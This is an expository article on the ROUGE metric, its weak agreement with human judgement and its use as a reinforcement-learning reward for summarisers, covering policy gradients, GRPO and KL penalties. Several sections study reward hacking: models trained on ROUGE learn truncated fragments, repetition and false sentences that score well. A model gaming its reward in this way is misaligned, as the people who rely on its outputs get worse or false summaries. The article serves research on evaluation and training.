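The gap between ROUGE scores and human preference became much wider when researchers began to summarise with large language models that follow a written instruction (a prompt). Earlier summarisers were trained on thousands of reference summaries from a particular dataset (fine-tuning), so they picked up its length, style and choice of content. A prompted model doesn't need to have seen those references.

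In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared three models: BRIO, a leading fine-tuned summariser; T0, a smaller instruction-following model trained partly on standard summarisation datasets; and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. For human evaluation, they used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, in case GPT-3 had already seen the older articles in the standard datasets. Three people chose the best and worst summary of each article, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. ROUGE needs reference summaries, so they computed it on 500 older articles from each standard test set.

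| Model | ROUGE-1, CNN | Chosen as best, CNN | ROUGE-1, XSum (BBC) | Chosen as best, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 38.5 | 36% | 49.7 | 20% |
| T0 | 35.1 | 8% | 44.2 | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 31.9 | 58% | 28.8 | 57% |

GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE score on both datasets, but evaluators clearly preferred its summaries. On XSum it trailed BRIO by 21 points. Deutsch and colleagues had found large ROUGE gaps to be reliable, but all their systems had been trained on the same references. Their finding evidently doesn't hold when one system has been trained to imitate the references and another has not. Results on a fourth dataset, Newsroom, fit this explanation. It was the only dataset T0 had not been trained on, and GPT-3 scored higher than T0 there, by 27.4 to 25.6.

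All three people chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. Its sentences were also longer, which may have helped it. None of the seven source-based metrics that Goyal and colleagues tried reproduced people's ranking on both datasets.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the same version of GPT-3 and found that its ranking depended on what its summaries were compared with. They scored highest of four models when judged against the article, at 3.76 out of 5, but lowest when judged against the reference. They contained 27% of the references' atomic content units, compared with 43% for BRIO. Length can't explain the lead over BART, because the two models' summaries had the same average length. GPT-3's low ROUGE scores correctly reflected that it covered less of the references' content. But the references themselves got the lowest rating against the article, at 2.94, so readers did not treat missing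 some of their content as a serious fault.

People who had not read the article also gave GPT-3 the highest scores. Liu and colleagues warn that developers adjust such models to please human raters, so the models may do well in open-ended comparisons for reasons unrelated to summarising.

Later work found a similar mismatch for commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to their code changes. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on describing code in words, cites a study in which people chose language models' messages as best in 78% of cases, even over human-written ones. BLEU and ROUGE aligned only weakly with these preferences.

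### Clinical summaries

Errors in medical summaries can harm patients, so hospitals have good reason to want reliable scores. Studies of medical summarisation still report ROUGE, usually alongside a review by doctors. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, for example, uses ROUGE as one of eight automatic metrics and also includes physicians' ratings.

Fixed thresholds are harder to defend. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* treats a long summary as close to the reference if it scores above 0.4 on ROUGE-1, 0.2 on ROUGE-2 and 0.3 on ROUGE-L. On average, the human summaries of news articles in *References Matter* scored just under 0.3 on ROUGE-L against one another, so many competent human writers would fail a similar test on news. In the handoff study, clinicians assessed safety separately from these thresholds.

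A high correlation between ROUGE and human preference does not always show that ROUGE can identify the better summary. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, ten physicians compared summaries by a language model with summaries by human experts. ROUGE measures how similar the two summaries are, while the physicians said which one was better. If the two are identical, ROUGE is 100 and the physician's preference is zero. The study therefore correlates ROUGE with the strength of the preference, ignoring its direction. A high correlation would show only that physicians have stronger preferences when the wording differs more.

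### Language models as judges

A language-model judge needs no reference, and developers can instruct it to rate any quality they choose. The review *Artificial Authority* describes one of the stronger results, in which Croxford and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to rate summaries of patients' records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and a physician about ten minutes. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* cites a study of commit messages in which GPT-4 agreed strongly with people and the older metrics did not.

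The GPT-4 judge in Liu and colleagues' study did no better than ROUGE, but it had a different task. It estimated how much of the reference's content a summary contained, and counting shared words is already a good way to do that. The model also dates from March 2023, so newer judges may do better. Judges built on GPT-3.5 did far worse than the GPT-4 judge on CNN/Daily Mail, with system-level correlations of about 0.4.

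Nguyen and colleagues note that language-model judges are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the type of document, and that most research on them uses news. In Croxford and colleagues' study, adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4o's ratings worse. A high correlation for one model, prompt and document type may therefore not hold when any of these changes.

### Whether to keep using ROUGE

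ROUGE takes very little compute, and anyone can trace a score to the words that produced it. The same software and settings always give the same score for the same text, so researchers can compare new summaries with older ones. A language-model judge's scores are harder to explain, and its provider may change or withdraw the model.

The evidence also supports some uses of ROUGE. It detects large differences between systems of the same kind, and it measures coverage of a reference about as well as more complex metrics do. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends it for tasks whose reference answers have a set length and style and contain particular terms. Writing incident reports in a fixed company format might be such a task. Deutsch and colleagues add that although many individual improvements of half a point are illusory, a long run of them will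 probably produce better systems.

ROUGE's agreement with human judgement varies so much between types of text that good results on news are weak evidence for other fields. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, found ROUGE unreliable for summaries of scientific papers. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, a 2008 study found low correlations between ROUGE and human judgement for summaries of meetings.

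In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter objects that agreement with ratings is only a stand-in for usefulness, and knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts whether a summary helps anyone do a task. One of Reiter's students trusted a set of summaries because their ROUGE scores were good, but the summaries were full of invented details that made them unacceptable for their purpose. Reiter also quotes a survey which found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main language-processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69% used nothing else.

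Reiter's main example is a study of computer-written notes on medical consultations. Doctors had to correct each note before releasing it, so the researchers measured usefulness by the correction time and the number of mistakes. Seven versions of ROUGE predicted both less well than edit distance, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance had some advantage because the doctors' task was editing. Even so, its correlation with editing time was only 0.55, and Reiter considers a metric useful only at about 0.7 or higher.

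## How ROUGE is turned into a training reward

A neural summariser usually learns by predicting reference summaries one word at a time. The training program shows the model an article and the opening words of its reference, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the reference's next word becomes more probable. If x is the article and y*₁ to y*ₙ are the words of the reference, training minimises the loss

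$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

which is low when the model gives every reference word a high probability.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons for going beyond training a model to predict the next word. The first, which it calls exposure bias, is that the model always continues from correct text during training but has to continue from its own output in use. It hasn't been trained to recover from its mistakes, so one bad word can lead to more. The second is that the loss scores single words and doesn't take into account the metric researchers use to evaluate the finished summary.

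Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, add that an article has many valid summaries, while the loss rewards only the reference word at each position. If the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on monday", a model that assigns most of its probability to "on" as the first word has a high loss there, even if it would go on to write "on monday the court rejected the appeal". That sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score.

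### The policy gradient

Training programs adjust a model's weights by following a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. ROUGE has no useful gradient. The weights determine the probabilities the model uses to pick words, but ROUGE scores only the words picked. A tiny change to a weight nearly always leaves those words, and therefore the score, unchanged.

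Lemberger (2020), in *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Summarization*, points out that the expected score over a model's sampled outputs changes smoothly with the model's weights, because the outputs' probabilities do. If a model writes "on monday the court rejected the appeal" (0.71 on ROUGE-L) 90% of the time and "the court rejected the appeal on" (0.92) 10% of the time, its expected score is 0.735. If a change in the weights makes the split 80% to 20%, the expected score rises to 0.756, although the most probable output stays the same.

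Reinforcement learning maximises this expected score. In its vocabulary, the model is a policy (a probability distribution over outputs) and the score is the reward. Write p_θ(y) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the output y for a given article, and R(y) for the output's ROUGE score. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, R(y)$$

R(y) does not depend on the weights, so only the probability needs differentiating. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

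$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) \right]$$

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so the training program can estimate it by sampling one output, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the output's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum over words, as in next-word training, so the program can differentiate it in the same way. ROUGE is used only as a multiplier, and any other score could replace it. This method, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

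An estimate from a single sample is very noisy. ROUGE is never negative, so any sampled output with a match becomes more probable, and a good output differs from a bad one only in how hard the update pushes. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise. An output that beats the baseline then becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less probable. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, set out why this introduces no bias, provided that b does not depend on the sampled output:

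$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) \right] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

### Self-critical training

Ranzato and colleagues used this method to train a model that writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article, with ROUGE-2 recall as the reward. They could not start from an untrained model, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word headlines and almost all of them would score zero. They first trained the model to predict the next word, then used reinforcement learning for the last two or three words of each headline and gradually extended it to the whole headline. They also trained a small linear model to predict the reward and used its predictions as the baseline.

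Training on ROUGE raised the ROUGE-2 score to 16.22 points, from 13.01 with next-word training. Another method addressed exposure bias but not the choice of metric, by sometimes giving the model its own previous word during training. It scored only 12.18, which suggests that on headlines most of the gain came from training on the metric itself. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the other method has its own flaw. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method teaches the model to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the reference.

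However, BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80 when Ranzato and colleagues trained on ROUGE-2. BLEU measures precision, and a recall reward does not penalise lower precision.

Rennie and colleagues simplified the baseline by using the reward of the model's own greedy output, which takes the most probable word at every step. Their method, self-critical training, needs no second model to predict rewards. It makes an output more probable only if that output scores higher than the one the model would currently produce in use. On image captions, self-critical training reached 106.3 on CIDEr, a caption metric based on n-gram overlap, compared with 104.9 for Ranzato and colleagues' method and 90.9 for next-word training.

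Paulus and colleagues applied self-critical training to summaries of whole articles, with ROUGE as the reward. If yˢ is the sampled output and ŷ is the greedy one, the loss is

$$L_{rl} = \left( R(\hat{y}) - R(y^s) \right) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

"A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization" warns that a model can raise its ROUGE score without writing better summaries, and for this reason also tests a mixed objective that combines the ROUGE reward with the usual next-word loss.

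In one update on the court sentence, with ROUGE-L as the reward, the greedy output is "on monday the court rejected the appeal", which is true and complete and scores 0.71. The sampled output is "the court rejected the appeal on", which is truncated but scores 0.92. The difference in brackets is −0.21, so minimising the loss raises the log-probability of every word in the sampled output, with a weight of 0.21. The sum also includes the end marker, the symbol a model produces when it has finished, so the update makes the model more likely to stop after "on".

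The effect is strongest on the sampled choices to which the model gave the lowest probability. For each sampled word, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that word is proportional to 0.21 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave "court" a probability of 0.9 after "the", this product is 0.021. If it gave stopping after "on" a probability of 0.02, the product is about 0.21, roughly ten times as large.

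Sampling the reference itself would score 1 and teach the model not to truncate, but the model doesn't see the reference when it writes and may not know which details it contains. Suppose the model has written "the court rejected the appeal on". Stopping there scores 0.92, while naming a day scores 1 if the day matches the reference and 0.86 if it doesn't. Stopping mid-phrase therefore has the higher expected score unless the model has more than a 46% chance of naming the right day.

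Rennie and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained on CIDEr. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, even though their version of CIDEr has safeguards against gaming. They solved it by counting the end marker as a word, so that a caption ending in "with a" contains n-grams that complete captions lack. This would not work for ROUGE-L, because the end marker comes last in every output and reference and so always lengthens the common subsequence by one. With the marker, the truncated court sentence would score 0.93 instead of 0.92.

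### Group relative policy optimisation

The greedy output is only one possible baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reported better results from a different one, with no extra computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now widely used to train language models, compares each output with others that the model sampled for the same input. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning, as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. GRPO avoids training the second model that PPO typically uses to estimate the baseline, which is about as large as the policy.

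GRPO samples a group of G outputs and gives output i, with reward r_i, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every word in the output gets this same advantage. Write ρ for a word's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the output. Leaving aside a penalty discussed below, each word in output i then contributes

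$$\min\left( \rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \right)$$

The training program adds up these contributions for each output, divides the sum by the output's length, and maximises the average over the group. Clipping removes any gain from raising ρ above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. This limits how far one batch of samples can change the model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question and made a single update for each batch. With a single update, ρ is 1, so the update is the policy gradient with A_i in place of the reward minus the baseline, and with each output's term divided by its length.

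Suppose that the group for the court article has four outputs. Their mean ROUGE-L score is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.37.

| Output | Description | ROUGE-L | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| on monday the court rejected the appeal | true, reordered | 0.71 | +0.25 |
| the court rejected the appeal on | truncated | 0.92 | +0.81 |
| the court upheld the appeal on monday | false | 0.86 | +0.63 |
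| judges dismissed his challenge this week | true paraphrase | 0.00 | −1.70 |

Training discourages the paraphrase far more strongly than it encourages or discourages any other sentence. It reinforces the truncated sentence most, and it reinforces the sentence that reverses the ruling about two and a half times as much as the true one in the first row. With ROUGE-1 as the reward, the true reordering would rank first, at +0.75, but the paraphrase would still be at −1.72.

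These advantages use a standard deviation that divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size gives +0.21, +0.70, +0.55 and −1.47. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and how varied the rewards are.

The other outputs in the group matter even more. If the model had not sampled the paraphrase, the remaining three outputs would have advantages of −1.35, +1.05 and +0.29, and only the true reordering would become less probable.

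GRPO also discards the size of the differences between scores when it divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias towards questions whose outputs score almost alike. This is awkward for a ROUGE reward, because Deutsch and colleagues found that gaps of half a point between systems predicted human preference about as well as chance, and GRPO can turn equally small gaps between outputs into strong training signals.

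Dividing by length can also encourage longer outputs, because a long output with a negative advantage gets a smaller penalty per word than a short one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out both divisions.

### From evaluation to search

These faults often do little harm in evaluation, which covers only the errors that the systems happen to make. Training, however, searches for outputs that score well by sampling outputs, making the high-scoring ones more probable, and sampling again from the changed model. If a certain kind of flawed output scores well, the model produces it more often, and further rounds reinforce it. Best-of-n also searches, by sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, but it leaves the model unchanged.

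Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioning model on each of four metrics and scored each trained version on all four. The scores show how much the result can depend on the metric used for training. Of the four, only METEOR can give credit for synonyms.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Reward: CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
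| Reward: BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward: METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

For each metric, the model trained on it scored highest. Training on ROUGE-L also improved the other three scores, whereas training on METEOR lowered all the others, including CIDEr by more than ten points. All four metrics measure similarity to human captions, and none measures quality directly.

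*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made the model's correct answers more frequent but did not increase the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts. If the same is true of summarisation, training on ROUGE mostly changes how often a model produces summaries it could already write, and the result depends heavily on the starting model.

### A definition of reward hacking

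Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Let R be the reward used in training and Q the true quality, and let J_R(π) and J_Q(π) be their expected values when policy π writes the outputs. The pair is hackable, within a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_Q(\pi) > J_Q(\pi')$$

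In other words, some change of policy raises the reward but lowers the quality. ROUGE-L meets this definition if π always writes the reordered court sentence and π′ always writes the truncated one.

The condition is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every possible policy, the only pairs that don't meet it are those that rank all policies identically and those in which R or Q is the same for every policy. Even a metric that puts individual outputs in the right order can rank policies wrongly. Suppose three summaries have quality 1, 0.8 and 0, and metric scores of 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always writes the second summary has an average quality of 0.8 and an average score of 0.4. A policy that writes the first half the time and the third half the time has a lower average quality, 0.5, but a higher average score, also 0.5.

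Almost every practical reward is hackable by this standard, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. They add that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that says when it has occurred. It starts from a base policy, which for a summariser would be the model after next-word training. R counts as a proxy for Q if the two have a positive correlation r across the base policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π that has been optimised for R is worse than the base policy:

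$$J_Q(\pi) < J_Q(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

One of their examples is a traffic simulator with average speed as the reward. In ordinary driving, faster traffic goes with shorter journeys. But during training, the controlled cars blocked the ramps onto a highway. This kept highway traffic fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

This definition fits the evidence on ROUGE well, because it allows for a correlation with quality that is real on ordinary outputs but breaks down under training. Applying it requires deciding what Q is. If training makes summaries cover more of the article but read worse, whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how much weight Q gives to coverage and readability. The definition also excludes cases where a model's ROUGE score rises but the quality of its summaries stays the same.

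### The KL penalty

A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ R(y) \right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

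where β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO subtracts it separately in the objective, after computing the advantages.

For a single article, setting the derivative to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1 gives the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

So training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Take the two court sentences from the self-critical update, and suppose that the starting model writes the complete one 100 times as often as the truncated one. With β = 0.1, the difference of 0.21 in ROUGE-L makes the truncated sentence about eight times more probable relative to the complete one, which remains 12 times as common. With β = 0.04 the factor is about 185, and the truncated sentence becomes the more common of the two. (GRPO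 rescales the rewards, so the same β has a different effect there.)

A strong enough penalty therefore preserves what the starting model already does well. Next-word training makes broken sentences unlikely, so the penalty helps keep the summaries fluent.

The penalty does much less for accuracy than for fluency, since a false sentence can be just as fluent as a true one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the true sentence "judges dismissed his challenge this week", which scores 0, and the false sentence "the court upheld the appeal on monday", which scores 0.86. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes the false sentence about 5,300 times as often as the true one. A larger β reduces this ratio, but the false sentence remains more likely. The penalty can also preserve the starting model's faults, such as the unsupported details that Maynez and colleagues found in most XSum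 summaries.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that KL is too lenient even towards outputs that the starting model would almost never write. The penalty on an output grows only with the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). They recommend the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π(y)/π_base(y) − 1 over the trained policy's outputs and so grows with the ratio itself. They also prove a guarantee. If ΔR and ΔQ are the changes in average reward and quality from the base policy, and σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations across the base policy's outputs, then

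$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left( \frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2} \right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between ROUGE and quality, a gain of one standard deviation in ROUGE guarantees some gain in quality only if χ² is below 1.33. A ROUGE gain that large requires a χ² of at least 1, so the guarantee covers only a narrow range. Above 1.33, quality may still improve, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

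In their experiment with a language model, adding a penalty helped a lot, and changing its form helped a little. They trained the model on scores from a small reward model, which had learned to predict human preferences, and used a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94.

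*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that the KL penalty fails when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. ROUGE avoids this failure because its scores always lie between 0 and 1, so no output can receive an unlimited reward.

The penalty also has drawbacks. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), it slows training and may not improve the result, and some recent projects have dropped it when training with rule-based rewards, such as checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. ROUGE is also a fixed rule, but the case for dropping the penalty is weaker there because a false or unfinished summary can easily outscore a good one, whereas a wrong answer rarely passes a check of the final number.

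## Readability, length and repetition after training on ROUGE

The best-known evidence that training on ROUGE can damage summaries comes from Paulus and colleagues. They first trained a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time, to predict the next word of the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries. They then trained one copy only to raise ROUGE-L and another on a mix of ROUGE-L and next-word prediction. For 100 test articles, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article). They saw the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which model had written which.

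| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered readability by 2.6 points. Relevance also fell by 0.8 points, even though ROUGE should be best at measuring content. The most common fault was a run of short, truncated sentences towards the end of the summary.

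In one published example, the models summarised an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed his 100th race for McLaren. The ROUGE-trained model's summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for next-word training and 44.00 for the mixed objective. It opens with a complete sentence about the missed race, then breaks into fragments such as "The race" and ends with "In" and "And", each punctuated as a sentence. The stray "And" is the summary's only match for the single "and" in the reference.

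That last word therefore raises the ROUGE-1 score. It can also raise ROUGE-L if the scoring program matches summaries sentence by sentence, because a one-word sentence can then match wherever it appears. Paulus and colleagues do not state whether they scored summaries this way or as one string of words, but their ROUGE-L scores are only two or three points below their ROUGE-1 scores, which is typical of sentence-by-sentence matching.

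With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. A lone "And" adds nothing to the ROUGE-2 score, which counts matching pairs of words, but a longer addition can raise F1 even when it matches the reference less often than the text already there. A model can therefore increase its reward by continuing well after it has used its best material.

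### The mixed objective

Paulus and colleagues reasoned that next-word prediction teaches a model what natural text looks like, so keeping some of it during reinforcement learning should protect readability. Their mixed objective adds the two losses from the previous section:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The next-word term can still influence training even though the reward term gets 624 times its weight, because the two losses differ in magnitude. Paulus and colleagues explain that γ corrects for this difference. ROUGE-L lies between 0 and 1, so the 3.6 points gained by training on it alone add only 0.036 to the reward. The next-word loss has no upper limit and adds up over every word of the reference, 53 on average.

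On those figures, a rise of about 22 in the next-word loss cancels the whole ROUGE gain, because 22 × 0.0016 is about 0.036. Over 53 words, that rise is 0.42 per word, equivalent to the model giving each reference word about a third less probability than before. A model that has learned to put a full stop after "in" could easily have a loss that much higher.

The mixed objective kept a little over half of the ROUGE-1 gain, and its summaries received the highest ratings for both readability and relevance. On a second dataset of New York Times articles, it kept nearly all of the gain. ROUGE-1 was 44.26 for the starting model, 47.22 with the reward alone and 47.03 with the mixture. But nobody rated those summaries, so the human evidence covers only one architecture on one dataset.

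The 2017 ratings also come without margins of error. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), a later study from the same laboratory, used the same scale and the same numbers of articles and raters. Its 95% confidence intervals for readability were ±0.16 to ±0.19. If the 2017 ratings were about as precise, the fall of 2.6 is far too large to be noise, but the mixed objective's lead of 0.28 over next-word training is borderline.

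The experiment also cannot show whether the ROUGE reward made the model repeat itself, because Paulus and colleagues prevented all their models from using the same three-word sequence twice in a test summary. They did this because human-written references almost never repeat one. The block could also have contributed to the fragments, since a model about to repeat a phrase had to write something else.

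### Repetition and copying in other recurrent models

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They also trained a recurrent summariser on CNN/Daily Mail with ROUGE-L as the reward, and used the same γ for the mixture. They left out the block on repetition to see what the training itself produced. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with BERTScore as the reward. The last column gives the percentage of the summaries' five-word sequences that were repeats.

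| Training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 29.46 | 62.77 | – |
| ROUGE-L only | 33.89 | 60.11 | – |
| ROUGE-L and next-word prediction | 33.07 | 61.38 | 66.8% |
| ROUGE-L and BERTScore | 33.61 | 65.01 | 50.4% |
| BERTScore and next-word prediction | 31.28 | 66.64 | 26.0% |
| BERTScore only | 30.96 | 66.93 | 22.0% |

(These ROUGE-L scores are lower than those in the first table partly because Li and colleagues joined each summary's sentences into one string before scoring.)

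The two models with ROUGE-L in their reward repeated themselves at least about twice as much as the two without it. Nallapati and colleagues had already noticed that recurrent summarisers were prone to repetition, and Li and colleagues do not report the rate for next-word training, so the table can't show how much ROUGE added. It does show that the choice of reward greatly affected repetition, since all the models started from the same weights.

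ROUGE-L can reward repetition. With "the court rejected the appeal on monday" as the reference, "on monday the court rejected the appeal" scores 0.71. Adding a second "on monday" at the end raises the score to 0.88, because all seven words of the reference now appear in the right order, and this gain outweighs the penalty for the two extra words. A model that cannot predict where the reference will mention the day can therefore score higher on average by mentioning it twice.

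On single-sentence news summaries, the pattern was less clear. The model trained on BERTScore alone repeated 7% of its words, compared with 12% for the ROUGE mixture, but the model trained on both BERTScore and next-word prediction repeated 20%. The ROUGE mixture did well on automatic measures. Training on ROUGE alone lowered BERTScore from 65.78 to 61.46, while the ROUGE mixture reached 66.50 with nearly the same ROUGE-L score.

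Li and colleagues also had people compare summaries of 500 randomly chosen items. On CNN/Daily Mail, judges found the model trained only on BERTScore more fluent than the ROUGE mixture in 54% of comparisons and less fluent in 32%. So a recurrent model could do without next-word prediction during reinforcement learning, at least when the reward was not ROUGE. This is evidence against blaming the 2017 failure entirely on weak models. But the ROUGE mixture was easy to beat on fluency, because two-thirds of the five-word sequences in its summaries were repeats. The judges also never saw summaries from the ROUGE-only model or the starting model.

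The mixed objective did not always produce readable summaries, even with the block on repetition. Kryściński and colleagues used it with γ at 0.9984 and a reward that weighted ROUGE-L nine times as heavily as novelty, meaning the use of three-word phrases that are not in the article. People rated the summaries 6.35 for readability, against 6.76 for those from the pointer-generator, which was not trained on ROUGE. Relevance ratings were about equal.

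The novelty reward is the more likely cause of that gap. About 17% of the two-word phrases in the new model's summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 2% for the pointer-generator, and a model that copies long passages keeps the journalist's grammar. Without the novelty reward, training on ROUGE made the models copy more, and the share of new two-word phrases fell from 14.1% to 12.9% in the basic model and from 15.3% to 10.9% in a version with an added language model.

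Other researchers changed the method in response to the 2017 result. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model out of its results table because the model's summaries were poorly readable. Its system uses reinforcement learning only to choose sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrites them. Human testers ranked its summaries of 100 articles above the pointer-generator's for readability and relevance. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric amplifies its flaws, and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) replaced the ROUGE reward with one learned from human ratings.

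### Pretrained summarisers

The recurrent models learned to write mainly from the summarisation dataset. Later summarisers such as BART and PEGASUS first learn from a large amount of general text, a stage called pretraining, so they are much more fluent when reinforcement learning begins. This should make fragments rarer, because a policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model samples. The 2017 example fits this explanation, since the model had already written the fragment "The Briton" as a sentence of its own after next-word training, before it was trained on ROUGE.

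Manakul and Gales (2020), in *CUED_speech at TREC 2020 Podcast Summarisation Track*, trained BART with a ROUGE-L reward to summarise podcast transcripts. They tried a reward weight of 0.9 and the reward alone, without next-word prediction. ROUGE-1 rose slightly in both cases, from 29.74 to 29.92 and 29.97.

NIST assessors then graded summaries of 179 episodes. Two of their yes-or-no questions, listed in *TREC 2020 Podcasts Track Overview* (2021), directly concern the faults found in 2017: whether the summary is in good English, and whether it starts and ends at good points. A third concerns redundant information. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

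| System | Good English | Good start and end | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, next-word prediction | 88.8 | 73.7 | 7.8 |
| Three BART models trained on ROUGE-L, combined | 88.3 | 77.1 | 7.8 |
| Nine BART models trained on ROUGE-L, combined | 86.6 | 76.5 | 10.1 |

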